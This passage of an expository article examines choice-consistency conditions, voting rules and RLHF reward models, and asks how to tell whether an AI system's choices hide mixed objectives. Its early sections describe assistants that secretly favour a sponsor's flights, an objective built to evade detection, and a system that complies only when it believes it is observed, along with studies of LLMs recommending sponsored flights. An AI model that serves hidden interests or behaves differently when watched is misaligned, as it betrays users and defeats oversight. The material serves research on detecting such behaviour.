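| Alternates between objectives | 47.9% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Weighs both every time | 47.2% | 33.8% | 37.9% |

The two assistants behave almost identically on the pair, but only the first violates the ratio condition. Testing for violations can therefore show that a system switches between objectives, but not that its motives are mixed. A sponsor who wanted to avoid detection would prefer an assistant that gave the sponsor's flights a small advantage every time.

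A fully compliant system also satisfies the condition, however bad its own aims or its principal's are. It never acts on v, so its choices contain no information about v. A system that completely ignores its principal passes too, and someone who sees only its choices can't tell it from an obedient one.

Compliance may also depend on whether the system thinks anyone is watching. Suleymanov suggests comparing the weight measured in the laboratory with the weight in ordinary use, since a drop could indicate that the system was only pretending to comply. The tester would need to use the same principal's preferences in both settings. Knowing u from the laboratory would also help the tester identify which of the two utilities in ordinary use is the principal's.

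### Explaining choices with several rankings

Alternating objectives can also explain single, fixed picks. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) allow a chooser to have several rankings and require only that each pick be the best option on its menu according to one of them. They describe a person who acts morally when the sacrifice is small enough and selfishly otherwise.

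An assistant might follow a similar rule by recommending the user's favorite available flight if it pays a commission of at least $5, and the flight with the highest commission if it doesn't. Suppose flights a, b and c are the user's first, second and third choices and pay commissions of $1, $6 and $10. From {b, c}, the assistant recommends b. When a is also available, it is the user's favorite but pays too little, so the assistant switches to c. This violates alpha, and two rankings, one by the user's preference and one by commission, explain the choices.

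A small change to the rule removes the violation. Suppose the assistant recommends the user's best flight if it is good enough for the user, and otherwise the flight with the highest commission. Its choices all follow one ranking, which puts the good-enough flights first, in the user's order, and the rest after them, by commission. The assistant therefore satisfies alpha on every menu, but the sponsor's interest still determines the recommendation whenever no flight is good enough.

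With enough rankings, any set of choices has an explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings always suffice for N options:

1. Let b be the pick from the full menu. For each other option a, write a ranking with a first and b second.
2. If the system picks some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a first explains it.
3. If the system picks b from a smaller menu, at least one option is missing. The ranking with that option first explains the pick, because b is the best of those that remain.

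Nineteen rankings can therefore explain anything an agent does with twenty tools, so an explanation that uses nineteen is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also show that, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. An explanation with two rankings is informative because it rules out most patterns when there are many options. The Luce Alignment Model is much more restrictive, because it allows only two objectives and keeps their relative weight the same on every menu.

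The smallest number of rankings that explains an agent's choices can still be misleading. A guest who always takes the second-largest of up to twenty slices of cake follows one simple rule, but explaining the guest's choices takes five rankings. Finding this number can also be hard. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, proves that deciding whether a given number of rankings is enough is NP-complete when that number is two or more, so no known method is fast on every large log.

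### Real systems with a conflict of interest

Nobody appears to have fitted the Luce Alignment Model to a real AI system, and Suleymanov's own examples use invented numbers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 23 language models were asked to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, and the system prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsors without requiring it. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

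In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the sponsor's commission, then estimated how much weight each model gave to the user's utility and the company's. Most models responded to the user's utility, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Wu and colleagues assume that a model adds the two utilities together before choosing, like the assistant above that weighs both every time. Choices between two flights aren't enough to tell whether models do this or alternate between objectives. Researchers could test both accounts by adding a third and fourth flight and recording choices from every combination.

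The second objective in this experiment came from the company's prompt, so a fitted v would not necessarily describe what the model itself prefers. The weight w would also depend on the prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when users first asked for a neutral comparison table. A developer should therefore measure w again whenever the prompt changes.

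The log must also record the full menus. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) made 4,800 requests to two small OpenAI models and logged only the type of product they chose, sometimes with the context. None of the 36 resulting comparisons settled which of two product improvements the simulated customers would value more. The method was cautious, so limited data may explain part of this result, and Gupta notes that richer logs could still reveal the preferences.

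If a tester recovers two utilities, changing the principal's stated preferences may show which utility is the principal's, because only that one should change in response. But both could change if the system's own aim is to please a grader and it assumes the grader wants what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model on documents that give it opposing beliefs about what the grader and the user want, then checking whose wishes it follows.

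## Choosing one response for many people

An assistant that serves a committee, a shared chat or a public consultation may have to give a single answer to people who want different ones. Its operator can generate several candidate responses, ask each person to rank them (or predict the rankings with a model), and apply a rule that picks one. Safety filters remove some candidates and regeneration replaces others, so the options can change while everyone's preferences stay the same.

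Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The operator uses the Borda count, in which each person gives a response one point for every response they rank below it.

| Menu | A | B | C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| {A, B} | 3 | 2 | | A |

When a filter removes C, the pick changes from B to A, even though C came last and nobody changed their mind. This violates contraction consistency (alpha). The two people who prefer B rank C between B and A, so each of them puts B two points ahead of A. The other three put A only one point ahead of B. Without C, each person's favorite gets a one-point lead, so the majority's choice, A, wins. If the operator had kept the original totals instead of recounting, B would have won both times.

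In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers should treat choosing one response for many people as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences. They pointed out that developers must first decide what the options are. A menu could be a few sampled responses, every possible response, or a set of probability distributions over responses.

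### When majorities form a cycle

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner. Of 23 people, four rank the responses in the order A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8).

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. Ranked pairs accepts the majority results in order of their margins, and skips any result that would complete a cycle. All three rules violate alpha on these preferences:

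| Rule | Pick from all three | Remove | New pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | A | B |
| Instant runoff | A | B | C |
| Ranked pairs | B | C | A |

No rule that picks one response and follows the majority on pairs can satisfy alpha for every set of preferences. In a cycle like the one in the earlier example with three users, whichever response the rule picks would lose a majority vote against one of the others. Returning several responses doesn't help, because alpha would require each of them to be chosen from every pair that includes it.

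Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if people disagree along a single dimension. Suppose the responses run from blunt to cautious, and each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With an odd number of people, majority preferences then form a ranking, with the median person's favourite first. Duncan Black proved this in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to this pattern.

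### Nine rules on changing menus

The table covers rules that the operator applies afresh to each menu. A rule passes only if it satisfies the condition for all possible preferences.

| Rule | Alpha | Beta | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | fails | fails | First places move between responses when the menu changes |
| Borda count | fails | fails | A response's points depend on how many others rank below it |
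| Top cycle | fails | passes | It keeps a whole cycle, but only the winner of a pair |
| Pareto set | passes | fails | A new response can be better for everyone than one old response but not another |
| Sum of fixed utilities | passes | passes | Each response has one total |
| Sum of utilities rescaled to each menu | fails | fails | Removing someone's worst response stretches their other differences |
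| Leximin | passes | passes | It ranks responses by fixed utilities, starting with the worst-off person |
| Nash bargaining, fixed fallback | passes | passes | Each response has one product of gains |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | fails | fails | It divides gains by the most each person could get from the menu |

Plurality picks the response with the most first places. It picks A from both menus in the five-person example, but it can violate alpha in other cases. Suppose four people rank the responses A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A wins with four first places, but if C is removed, B wins by five to four. Plurality can also violate beta. Suppose one person prefers A and another prefers B, so the two responses tie. If the operator adds a response that only A's supporter ranks first, it ties with B and A is no longer chosen.

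The Borda count also fails beta. If one person ranks the responses A, C, B and another ranks them B, A, C, then A and B tie when they are the only options, but A wins by three points to two when C is included. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, prove that every rule that adds up points for positions can change its choice when a losing response is removed.

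When there are no majority ties, the top cycle is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside the group. It returns A, B and C from a cycle but only A from the pair {A, B}, so it fails alpha. It satisfies a stronger form of beta, as Brandt and Dong report, and removing a response from outside the group never changes the result. However, the group can be too large. Suppose three people rank four responses A, B, D, C; B, D, C, A; and C, A, B, D. The top cycle contains all four, although everyone prefers B to D.

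The Pareto set contains every response except those that are worse for everyone than some other response on the menu. In the five-person example, it contains both A and C when they are the only options. It violates beta because adding B removes C, which everyone ranks below B, but leaves A in the set.

The remaining rules need numbers, so suppose the three people who prefer A value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 10 and 5. The totals are 30 for A, 47 for B and 10 for C, so B wins with or without C.

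If the operator instead rescales each person's values so that their worst response on the menu gets 0 and their best gets 10, nothing changes while C is on the menu. When C is removed, the three people's small preference for A over B becomes a 10-point difference, and A wins by 30 to 20. Rescaling also violates beta, because adding a response can break a tie. If one person values A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0 and another values them at 0, 10 and 5, then A and B tie as a pair, but B beats A by 18 to 10 when C is added.

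Leximin compares the worst-off person under each response, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. It picks B, because nobody values B below 9, whereas A and C are each worth 0 to somebody.

Nash bargaining multiplies everyone's gains over a fallback, such as a refusal to answer, and picks the response with the largest product. If the fallback is available on every menu and its value stays fixed, the ranking of responses doesn't change from menu to menu. If the fallback were instead each person's worst response on the menu, the rule would violate beta in the five-person example, because A and B would tie without C but B would win with it.

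The choice between these rules matters even when all of them are consistent. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two responses tie when the values are added, but the one worth the same to everyone ranks higher when they are multiplied.

One way to apply a Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to a finite menu is to calculate each person's gain from each response as a share of the most that person could gain from any response on the menu, then pick the response whose smallest share is largest. Suppose two people gain 6 and 3 from A, 4 and 5 from B, and 12 and 1 from C.

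| Menu | Shares from A | Shares from B | Shares from C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 100%, 60% | 67%, 100% | | B |
| {A, B, C} | 50%, 60% | 33%, 100% | 100%, 20% | A |

C doubles the most the first person could gain, so the rule favours that person more, even though it doesn't pick C. This violates alpha. If B gave gains of 3 and 6 instead, A and B would tie without C, but only A would win with C available, which violates beta.

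### Arrow's theorem as a result about choice

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Brandt and Harrenstein state his theorem in terms of choices from menus. When at least three responses are possible, no rule for two or more people can meet all of these conditions, whatever the people's preferences turn out to be:

- If everyone prefers one response to another, the rule does not choose the worse one from that pair.
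- The choice from a menu depends only on people's preferences among the responses on it. This is Arrow's independence condition.
- The choices from different menus satisfy alpha and beta.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preference between two responses always prevails.

Recomputing the Borda count on each menu satisfies independence but violates alpha. Keeping the totals from the original menu satisfies alpha and beta but, as shown earlier, violates independence.

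Giving up beta does not solve the operator's problem if alpha and gamma still hold. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the only rules left are oligarchies. Under an oligarchy, the group prefers one response to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch has the opposite preference. The Pareto set is the case where everyone is an oligarch. It is fair, but it leaves the operator with many responses to choose from when the group is large and varied.

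Dropping transitivity and ruling out only cycles of strict preference helps little. Brandt and Harrenstein cite a 1972 theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein for groups of more than three people. If extra support for a tied response always breaks the tie, then somebody must have a veto, meaning that when the rule chooses between two responses, it never rejects the one that person prefers. A later result needs no assumption about ties, but it applies only when the rule treats all responses alike and there are more possible responses than people. A language model nearly always has enough possible responses to meet the second condition.

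Giving up alpha achieves more. Brandt and Dong call it the main cause of these impossibility results, and the top cycle keeps a strong form of beta without giving anyone special power. But it is then hard to pick a single response. One majority-based rule returns a single winner and satisfies gamma, but according to *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022), it cannot treat all the options alike. It needs a fixed order of the options to break cycles. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A comes first in the fixed order, the rule discards A's win over B and picks B. An operator would have to justify that order to people who prefer A.

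### What comparable utilities require

Adding up fixed utilities satisfies alpha and beta, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It avoids Arrow's result because it uses information that rankings leave out. In the example above, the three people prefer A to B by one point each and the other two prefer B by ten, so B wins. If the three preferred A by ten points each and the two preferred B by one, A would win, although every ranking would be the same.

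Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when numbers measure the strength of each person's preferences but can't be compared between people. To add up utilities, the operator must know that one point means the same for everyone. Leximin requires comparisons of how well off people are. Nash bargaining requires neither, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, its ranking of A and B depends on how much people value a third option, the fallback.

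Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. Even if it does, pairwise comparisons, the standard feedback for training language models, may not reveal the total. Halpern and colleagues show that these comparisons can look identical for groups with different total utilities. Suppose the chance that a person picks A over B follows a logistic curve in the difference between their utilities. If 80% of people prefer A by one point and 20% prefer B by ten, A wins about 58% of comparisons. A would also win about 58% if everyone preferred it by a third of a point. Total utility is higher with B in the first group and with A in the second.

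Collecting more information from each person can help identify what a group prefers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a group. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

A simpler option is for everyone to grade each response as good, acceptable or poor, and for the operator to pick the response with the highest median grade. Suppose that, in the five-person example, three people grade A good and B acceptable, and two grade A poor and B good. A's median is then good and B's is acceptable, so A wins with or without C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Arrow came to accept, late in life, that grades open possibilities his theorem had excluded. But this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good" and don't regrade the remaining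 responses when one disappears. The same applies to an AI model that predicts people's grades, since its predictions may depend on the menu if it scores all the responses together.

### Whether a group's choices should be consistent

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard for individuals to groups. A group has no single mind to be confused, and a cycle can accurately reflect what its members want. In the 23-person example, a system that satisfied alpha would have to overrule a majority on at least one pair of options. The people in that majority could reasonably object that the system put consistency ahead of what they wanted.

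Arrow replied that a consistent group reaches the same choice whatever path it takes. The economist Charles Plott later made this precise. If a group divides a menu into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners, its final choice should not depend on how it divided the menu. The final choice does depend on the division when the group's preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first and the winner faces A, A wins.

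This is a practical concern for AI systems that work in stages. The Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, drafts statements that a group with different opinions might agree on. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 16 statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a majority-based voting rule called Schulze selects one. The machine does this four times, and the members then rank the four winners themselves. Schulze follows the majority when there are only two options, so it violates alpha whenever the majority preferences form a cycle. The outcome could therefore depend on which statements happen to be in the same batch.

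Consistency also protects against manipulation. In the five-person example, everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse rewrite of B. Someone who wanted B to win could add it. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) explains that only a few voting rules ignore exact clones, which are responses that everyone ranks next to each other. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze are among them, and all three would pick A from both menus here. People can also misreport their preferences. If the three people who prefer A claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, A would win under Borda with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B.

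However, the other candidates can contain information that a fair rule should use. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a rule that ignores clones treats this as a choice between one neutral statement and the insult, and a slight majority could choose the insult. They propose a proportional veto, which lets a group with 45% of the people block a statement if its members all prefer more than 55% of the possible statements to it. Such a group could block the insult here, because its members prefer 99% of the statements to it.

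If the operator calculated those percentages from the current menu, this rule would violate alpha. After a filter deleted 98 of the neutral statements, the minority would prefer only half the menu to the insult and could no longer block it, while the other 55% could block the neutral statement. Chooi and colleagues instead measure the percentages against everything the model might write, so deleting duplicates from a menu doesn't change which statements a group can block. This suggests a reasonable compromise, in which other candidates can affect the choice only through a standard that stays fixed when the menu changes.

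The case for contraction consistency (alpha) is stronger for a deployed assistant than for a legislature, because software often assembles the set of options and outsiders may be able to influence it. But when the assistant serves several people, a reversal in its choices is weak evidence of a hidden objective. A tester should first check whether the stakeholders' own preferences and the published rule explain the reversal.

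Some operators don't have to pick a single response. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a pilot with hundreds of participants that produced five statements to represent the range of American views on personalising chatbots. An assistant could also present several positions in one answer.

### When a filter removes a losing response

The operator should filter the responses before anyone ranks them and merge near-duplicates at the same point, using their content as well as the rankings. If C is only a rewrite of B, the five people are really choosing between A and B, and A should win.

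If a slower check or a new policy removes C after the operator has counted the rankings, the operator should normally keep B. Recounting without C would let A's supporters change the result by reporting C to the filter, even though C had no chance of winning. If the filter removes B instead, the operator should take the next response in the stored order, which is A. This procedure follows one ranking, so it satisfies alpha.

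If the operator keeps B, three of the five people get a response they like less than A, the only other one still available. An operator who has promised to follow the majority should not use the Borda count. Ranked pairs would pick A before and after the removal. When majority preferences form a cycle, its choice could still switch after a removal, so the operator should announce in advance whether a late removal leads to a new count.

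Regeneration needs different treatment because people have not yet judged the new response. Suppose the operator replaces C with D, and everyone ranks D last. The Borda totals become 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for D, so A replaces B as the winner. The two choices together violate the weak axiom but not alpha. With fixed utilities or grades, the operator needs only judgements of D, and if A or B won before, only D can displace it. With rankings, the operator should treat the new menu as a new decision and tell the stakeholders that it is one.

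Before deployment, the operator can measure how often this problem would arise by recounting past decisions with each losing response removed in turn. With 16 candidates, this takes 15 extra counts per decision and no new rankings. Where the winner changes, the operator should check whether the removed response was a near-duplicate, part of a majority cycle, or a sign of how strongly people felt. Merging near-duplicates fixes the first problem, and asking people to grade the responses may help show strength of feeling. A cycle requires a tie-breaking rule, which the operator must choose before seeing the responses.

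## Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

Developers of most chat assistants collect comparisons from many people in advance, pool them, and use them to train a reward model that scores every possible response to a prompt. The system then uses these scores instead of having people vote on each answer.

### One fixed score per response

For each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is Luce's rule for pairs. If the responses have scores r(x) and r(y), the annotator picks x with probability

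1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

A lead of one point gives x a 73% chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most likely, by minimising the sum over all comparisons of

ln(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))).

A trained reward model scores each response separately, so a system that returns the highest-scored candidate satisfies alpha and beta across all menus, even if the annotators' majority preferences form a cycle.

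This is little evidence of whether the scores are good. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a response that every annotator prefers to its rival can still score lower, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

### How the training comparisons set the order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if developers pool the annotators' judgements and sample pairs evenly, the reward model's scores rank the responses by Borda count. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals the response's average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so a response that wins more often in the data must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality between win rates to Ernst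 Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Under those assumptions, we can calculate the scores for the earlier five-person example, in which three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, and B always beats C. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we set the lowest score in each row to 0.

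| Responses in the training data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | B |
| A and B | 0.41 | 0 | | A |

Each model is consistent on every menu it is given after training. But adding C to the training data reverses the order of A and B, just as adding C to the menu does when an operator recounts the Borda totals each time. A tester who varied only the finished system's menus would miss this. Blocking C after training does not undo the reversal, so the first model still returns B from {A, B}, although three of the five people prefer A.

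The ranking of A and B also depends on how often C appears. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same pool, B scores higher than A exactly when C makes up more than 20% of the pool. C's share usually depends on what a language model happened to write, so a reversal caused by it is a fault in most cases. There is some reason to prefer B, since nobody ranks it last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. A developer who wants to favour such responses should still choose the pool deliberately.

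To find such reversals, a developer can use the existing judgements to retrain the reward model with one kind of response left out, then check whether the others keep their order.

Some developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first with or without C. If the majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, each response wins once and all three tie.

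Pooling can also hide a mixed objective. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some annotators judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model merges the two standards into one score per response. Because that score is fixed, no test of alpha or beta can detect the mixture. Their alternative estimates a range of possible scores for each response, which is wide where the two standards disagree. Choosing cautiously within that range made the model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

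### Policies trained against the score

Developers often use the reward model to train the language model itself. They reward high-scoring responses but subtract a penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for drifting from the original model. For a menu S of allowed responses, the aim is to choose probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/k) Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the original model's probability for each response and a larger k gives the reward more influence.

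1. Let w(y) = π₀(y) exp(k r(y)), and let W be the sum of w over S.
2. The expression above then equals (1/k) times ln W − Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / (w(y)/W)).
3. The last sum is itself a KL divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π(y) = w(y)/W for every response.

The best policy therefore follows Luce's rule with weights w, so ruling out a response leaves the ratios between the other responses' probabilities unchanged. Ideally, retraining the model with some responses forbidden would give the same probabilities as keeping the old model and resampling whenever it produced a forbidden response.

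Training can magnify a small reversal. In the example, B scores 0.31 points higher than A. If the original model produced A and B equally often, the trained model would produce B 1.4 times as often as A with k = 1, and 21 times as often with k = 10.

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Each pick is consistent given its batch, but the overall probabilities can violate both Luce's condition and regularity. Suppose n is 2, the language model produces A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and the scores rank B first, then A, then C.

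| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three allowed | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| C ruled out before sampling | 16% | 84% | |

Allowing C raises A's probability because A often wins when it is drawn with C. A tester who saw only the final answers might suspect that the preferences were unstable, even though the scores never changed.

### Near-duplicate responses

Obeying Luce's condition is a drawback when several responses say the same thing, as with the commuter's two buses. If a trained policy gives answer A 50% of the time and each of two wordings of answer B 25% of the time, a filter that blocks one wording of B raises A to 67%, even though the other wording is still available.

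In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed that the same assumption can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order when annotators choose from more than two. They used short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on the pairs predicted about 70% of choices between two new answers, but one trained on the sets of four did worse than chance.

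The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each won about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer won 30%. Luce's rule therefore gives GPT-3.5 a higher score. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, would fail here because GPT-3.5 would record 90 wins over GPT-4 and only 70 losses for every 100 choices.

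Duplicates of one answer can change how two others rank, even when annotators see only pairs. Suppose the training data contains four wordings of A, four of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between wordings of the same answer. C makes up 11% of the pool, so A scores higher than B. Adding two more wordings of C raises its share to 27%, and B then scores higher than A.

To limit how much near-duplicate responses change a reward model's scores, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates then split roughly the weight that one would have alone. The paper proves that adding a close enough copy barely changes any score, provided that each annotator values similar responses similarly.

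Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator. With standard training, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weights, average scores stayed roughly the same. They built the case to show the problem, so it does not measure how common the problem is.

The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity, and they protect only against copies. In the five-person example, everyone prefers B to C, so C does not count as a copy of B, no matter how similar their text is, and adding C can still reverse the ranking of A and B.

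#### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

People may also compare near-copies in a way that no single score per response can capture. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Relative to unrelated models, the log-odds across all pairs of versions of the same model were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

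It is unclear whether this carries over to reward models, because Arena scores rate a whole language model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. The effect is plausible because two drafts from the same model are near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs in a set of human judgements of summaries, but not when they used only the training portion of the data.

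They also tested four language models as judges that saw all the candidates at once and so did not give each answer a fixed score. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one candidate moved the log-odds towards the other candidate by 0.10 on average, enough to turn even odds into 52.5 to 47.5. Within individual prompts the average shift was only 0.03, which could be chance, although two of the judges showed a clear shift of 0.12. Part of the 0.10 shift may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

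### Maximal lotteries

A developer can avoid forcing a majority cycle into one ranking by choosing probabilities directly from the pairwise results. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every response y on the menu,

Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

On average, a response drawn from the lottery does at least as well as any fixed alternative. In the five-person example, A beats both B and C by 20 percentage points, so the lottery always picks A, whether or not C is an option.

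In the earlier cycle, where majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, the lottery gives each response a one-third chance. When the margins differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-person example from Conitzer and colleagues, the probabilities are 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C.

If we treat whole lotteries as the options, maximal lotteries satisfy alpha and gamma. A lottery that is unbeaten on a menu is also unbeaten on any smaller menu that still contains every response it gives positive probability, and a lottery that is unbeaten on two menus is unbeaten on their union. The probabilities of individual responses can still violate regularity. Removing z from the cycle leaves x as the certain winner, so y's probability falls from one third to zero. This violation comes from the stakeholders' own preferences and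 is reasonable, since y had a chance only because z beats x.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested the five-person example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with three colours as the responses and 2,048 simulated comparisons. Standard reward training put nearly all the probability on the majority's favourite when there were two colours, and on its rival when there were three. A method that approximates a maximal lottery chose the majority's favourite both times. When preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about 33%, while standard training settled on one arbitrary colour. Choosing one of three words is a much easier task than writing open-ended answers.

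How often cycles occur in practice is also uncertain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That cannot hold for every number of responses, because with three responses and uniformly random rankings, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 9%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

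It is impossible to list every response a language model could give. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Without a KL penalty, that policy is a maximal lottery. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when no two responses tie, the policy returns a single response exactly when one response beats every other by majority.

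Some versions of the method replace the predicted win rate with another payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that these versions still select the majority winner if and only if every win rate below 50% has a lower payoff than a win rate of exactly 50%, and no win rate above 50% does.

Developers usually keep a KL penalty here too. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. In it, the probability of each response is proportional to

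π₀(y) exp(k P(y, π)),

where P(y, π) is the share of people who prefer y to a response drawn from the policy. This looks like Luce's rule, but the score now depends on the policy, and so on the menu.

The penalty can bring back the original reversal. In the five-person example, A is more likely than B only if the policy produces C less than 20% of the time. If the original model produces all three equally often, that requires a k above about 2.3. With a smaller k, and so a stronger penalty, B is more likely than A when C is allowed and less likely when C is not. A developer who wants the consistency of a maximal lottery therefore has to let the policy move far enough from the original model.

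*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how much average utility each method can lose in the worst case. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, while the loss from standard reward training can be unlimited if developers do not draw the comparison pairs independently from one distribution. Nash learning can still choose the response with lower total utility. With the utilities given earlier for the five people, the maximal lottery picks A, worth 30 in total, over B, worth 47.

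### Separate reward models for each group

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group instead of pooling their comparisons. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates a case that suits this approach, with 60 raters in three equal groups that prefer concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Raters within a group agree 80 to 85% of the time, but preferences conflict between groups.

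Each group's scores satisfy alpha and beta, but the system still needs a rule for combining them. It could pick a group with probability proportional to its size and return that group's favourite. The table compares this rule with the other methods when the developer retrains after each removal and ignores any KL penalty.

| Method | A, B, C | A, B | Cycle of x, y, z | Cycle without z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
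| Bradley-Terry, all judgements | B | A | tie | x |
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | A | A | tie | x |
| Maximal lottery | A | A | a third each | x |
| Random group | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | a third each | x 67%, y 33% |

Picking a group at random is a random utility model, so it always satisfies regularity. However, two-fifths of the answers in the first example then go against the majority. An outside tester would also correctly see the system as alternating between objectives.

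Adding the groups' scores gives one stable ranking instead, but the scores must be comparable between groups. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the combining rule affected how well the system matched each group's rankings. With a reward based on agreement between rankings, the best rule reached an average alignment score of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for a baseline trained on averaged preferences. These scores measure agreement with the groups. Measuring consistency as well would require removing responses from the training data and fitting the models again.
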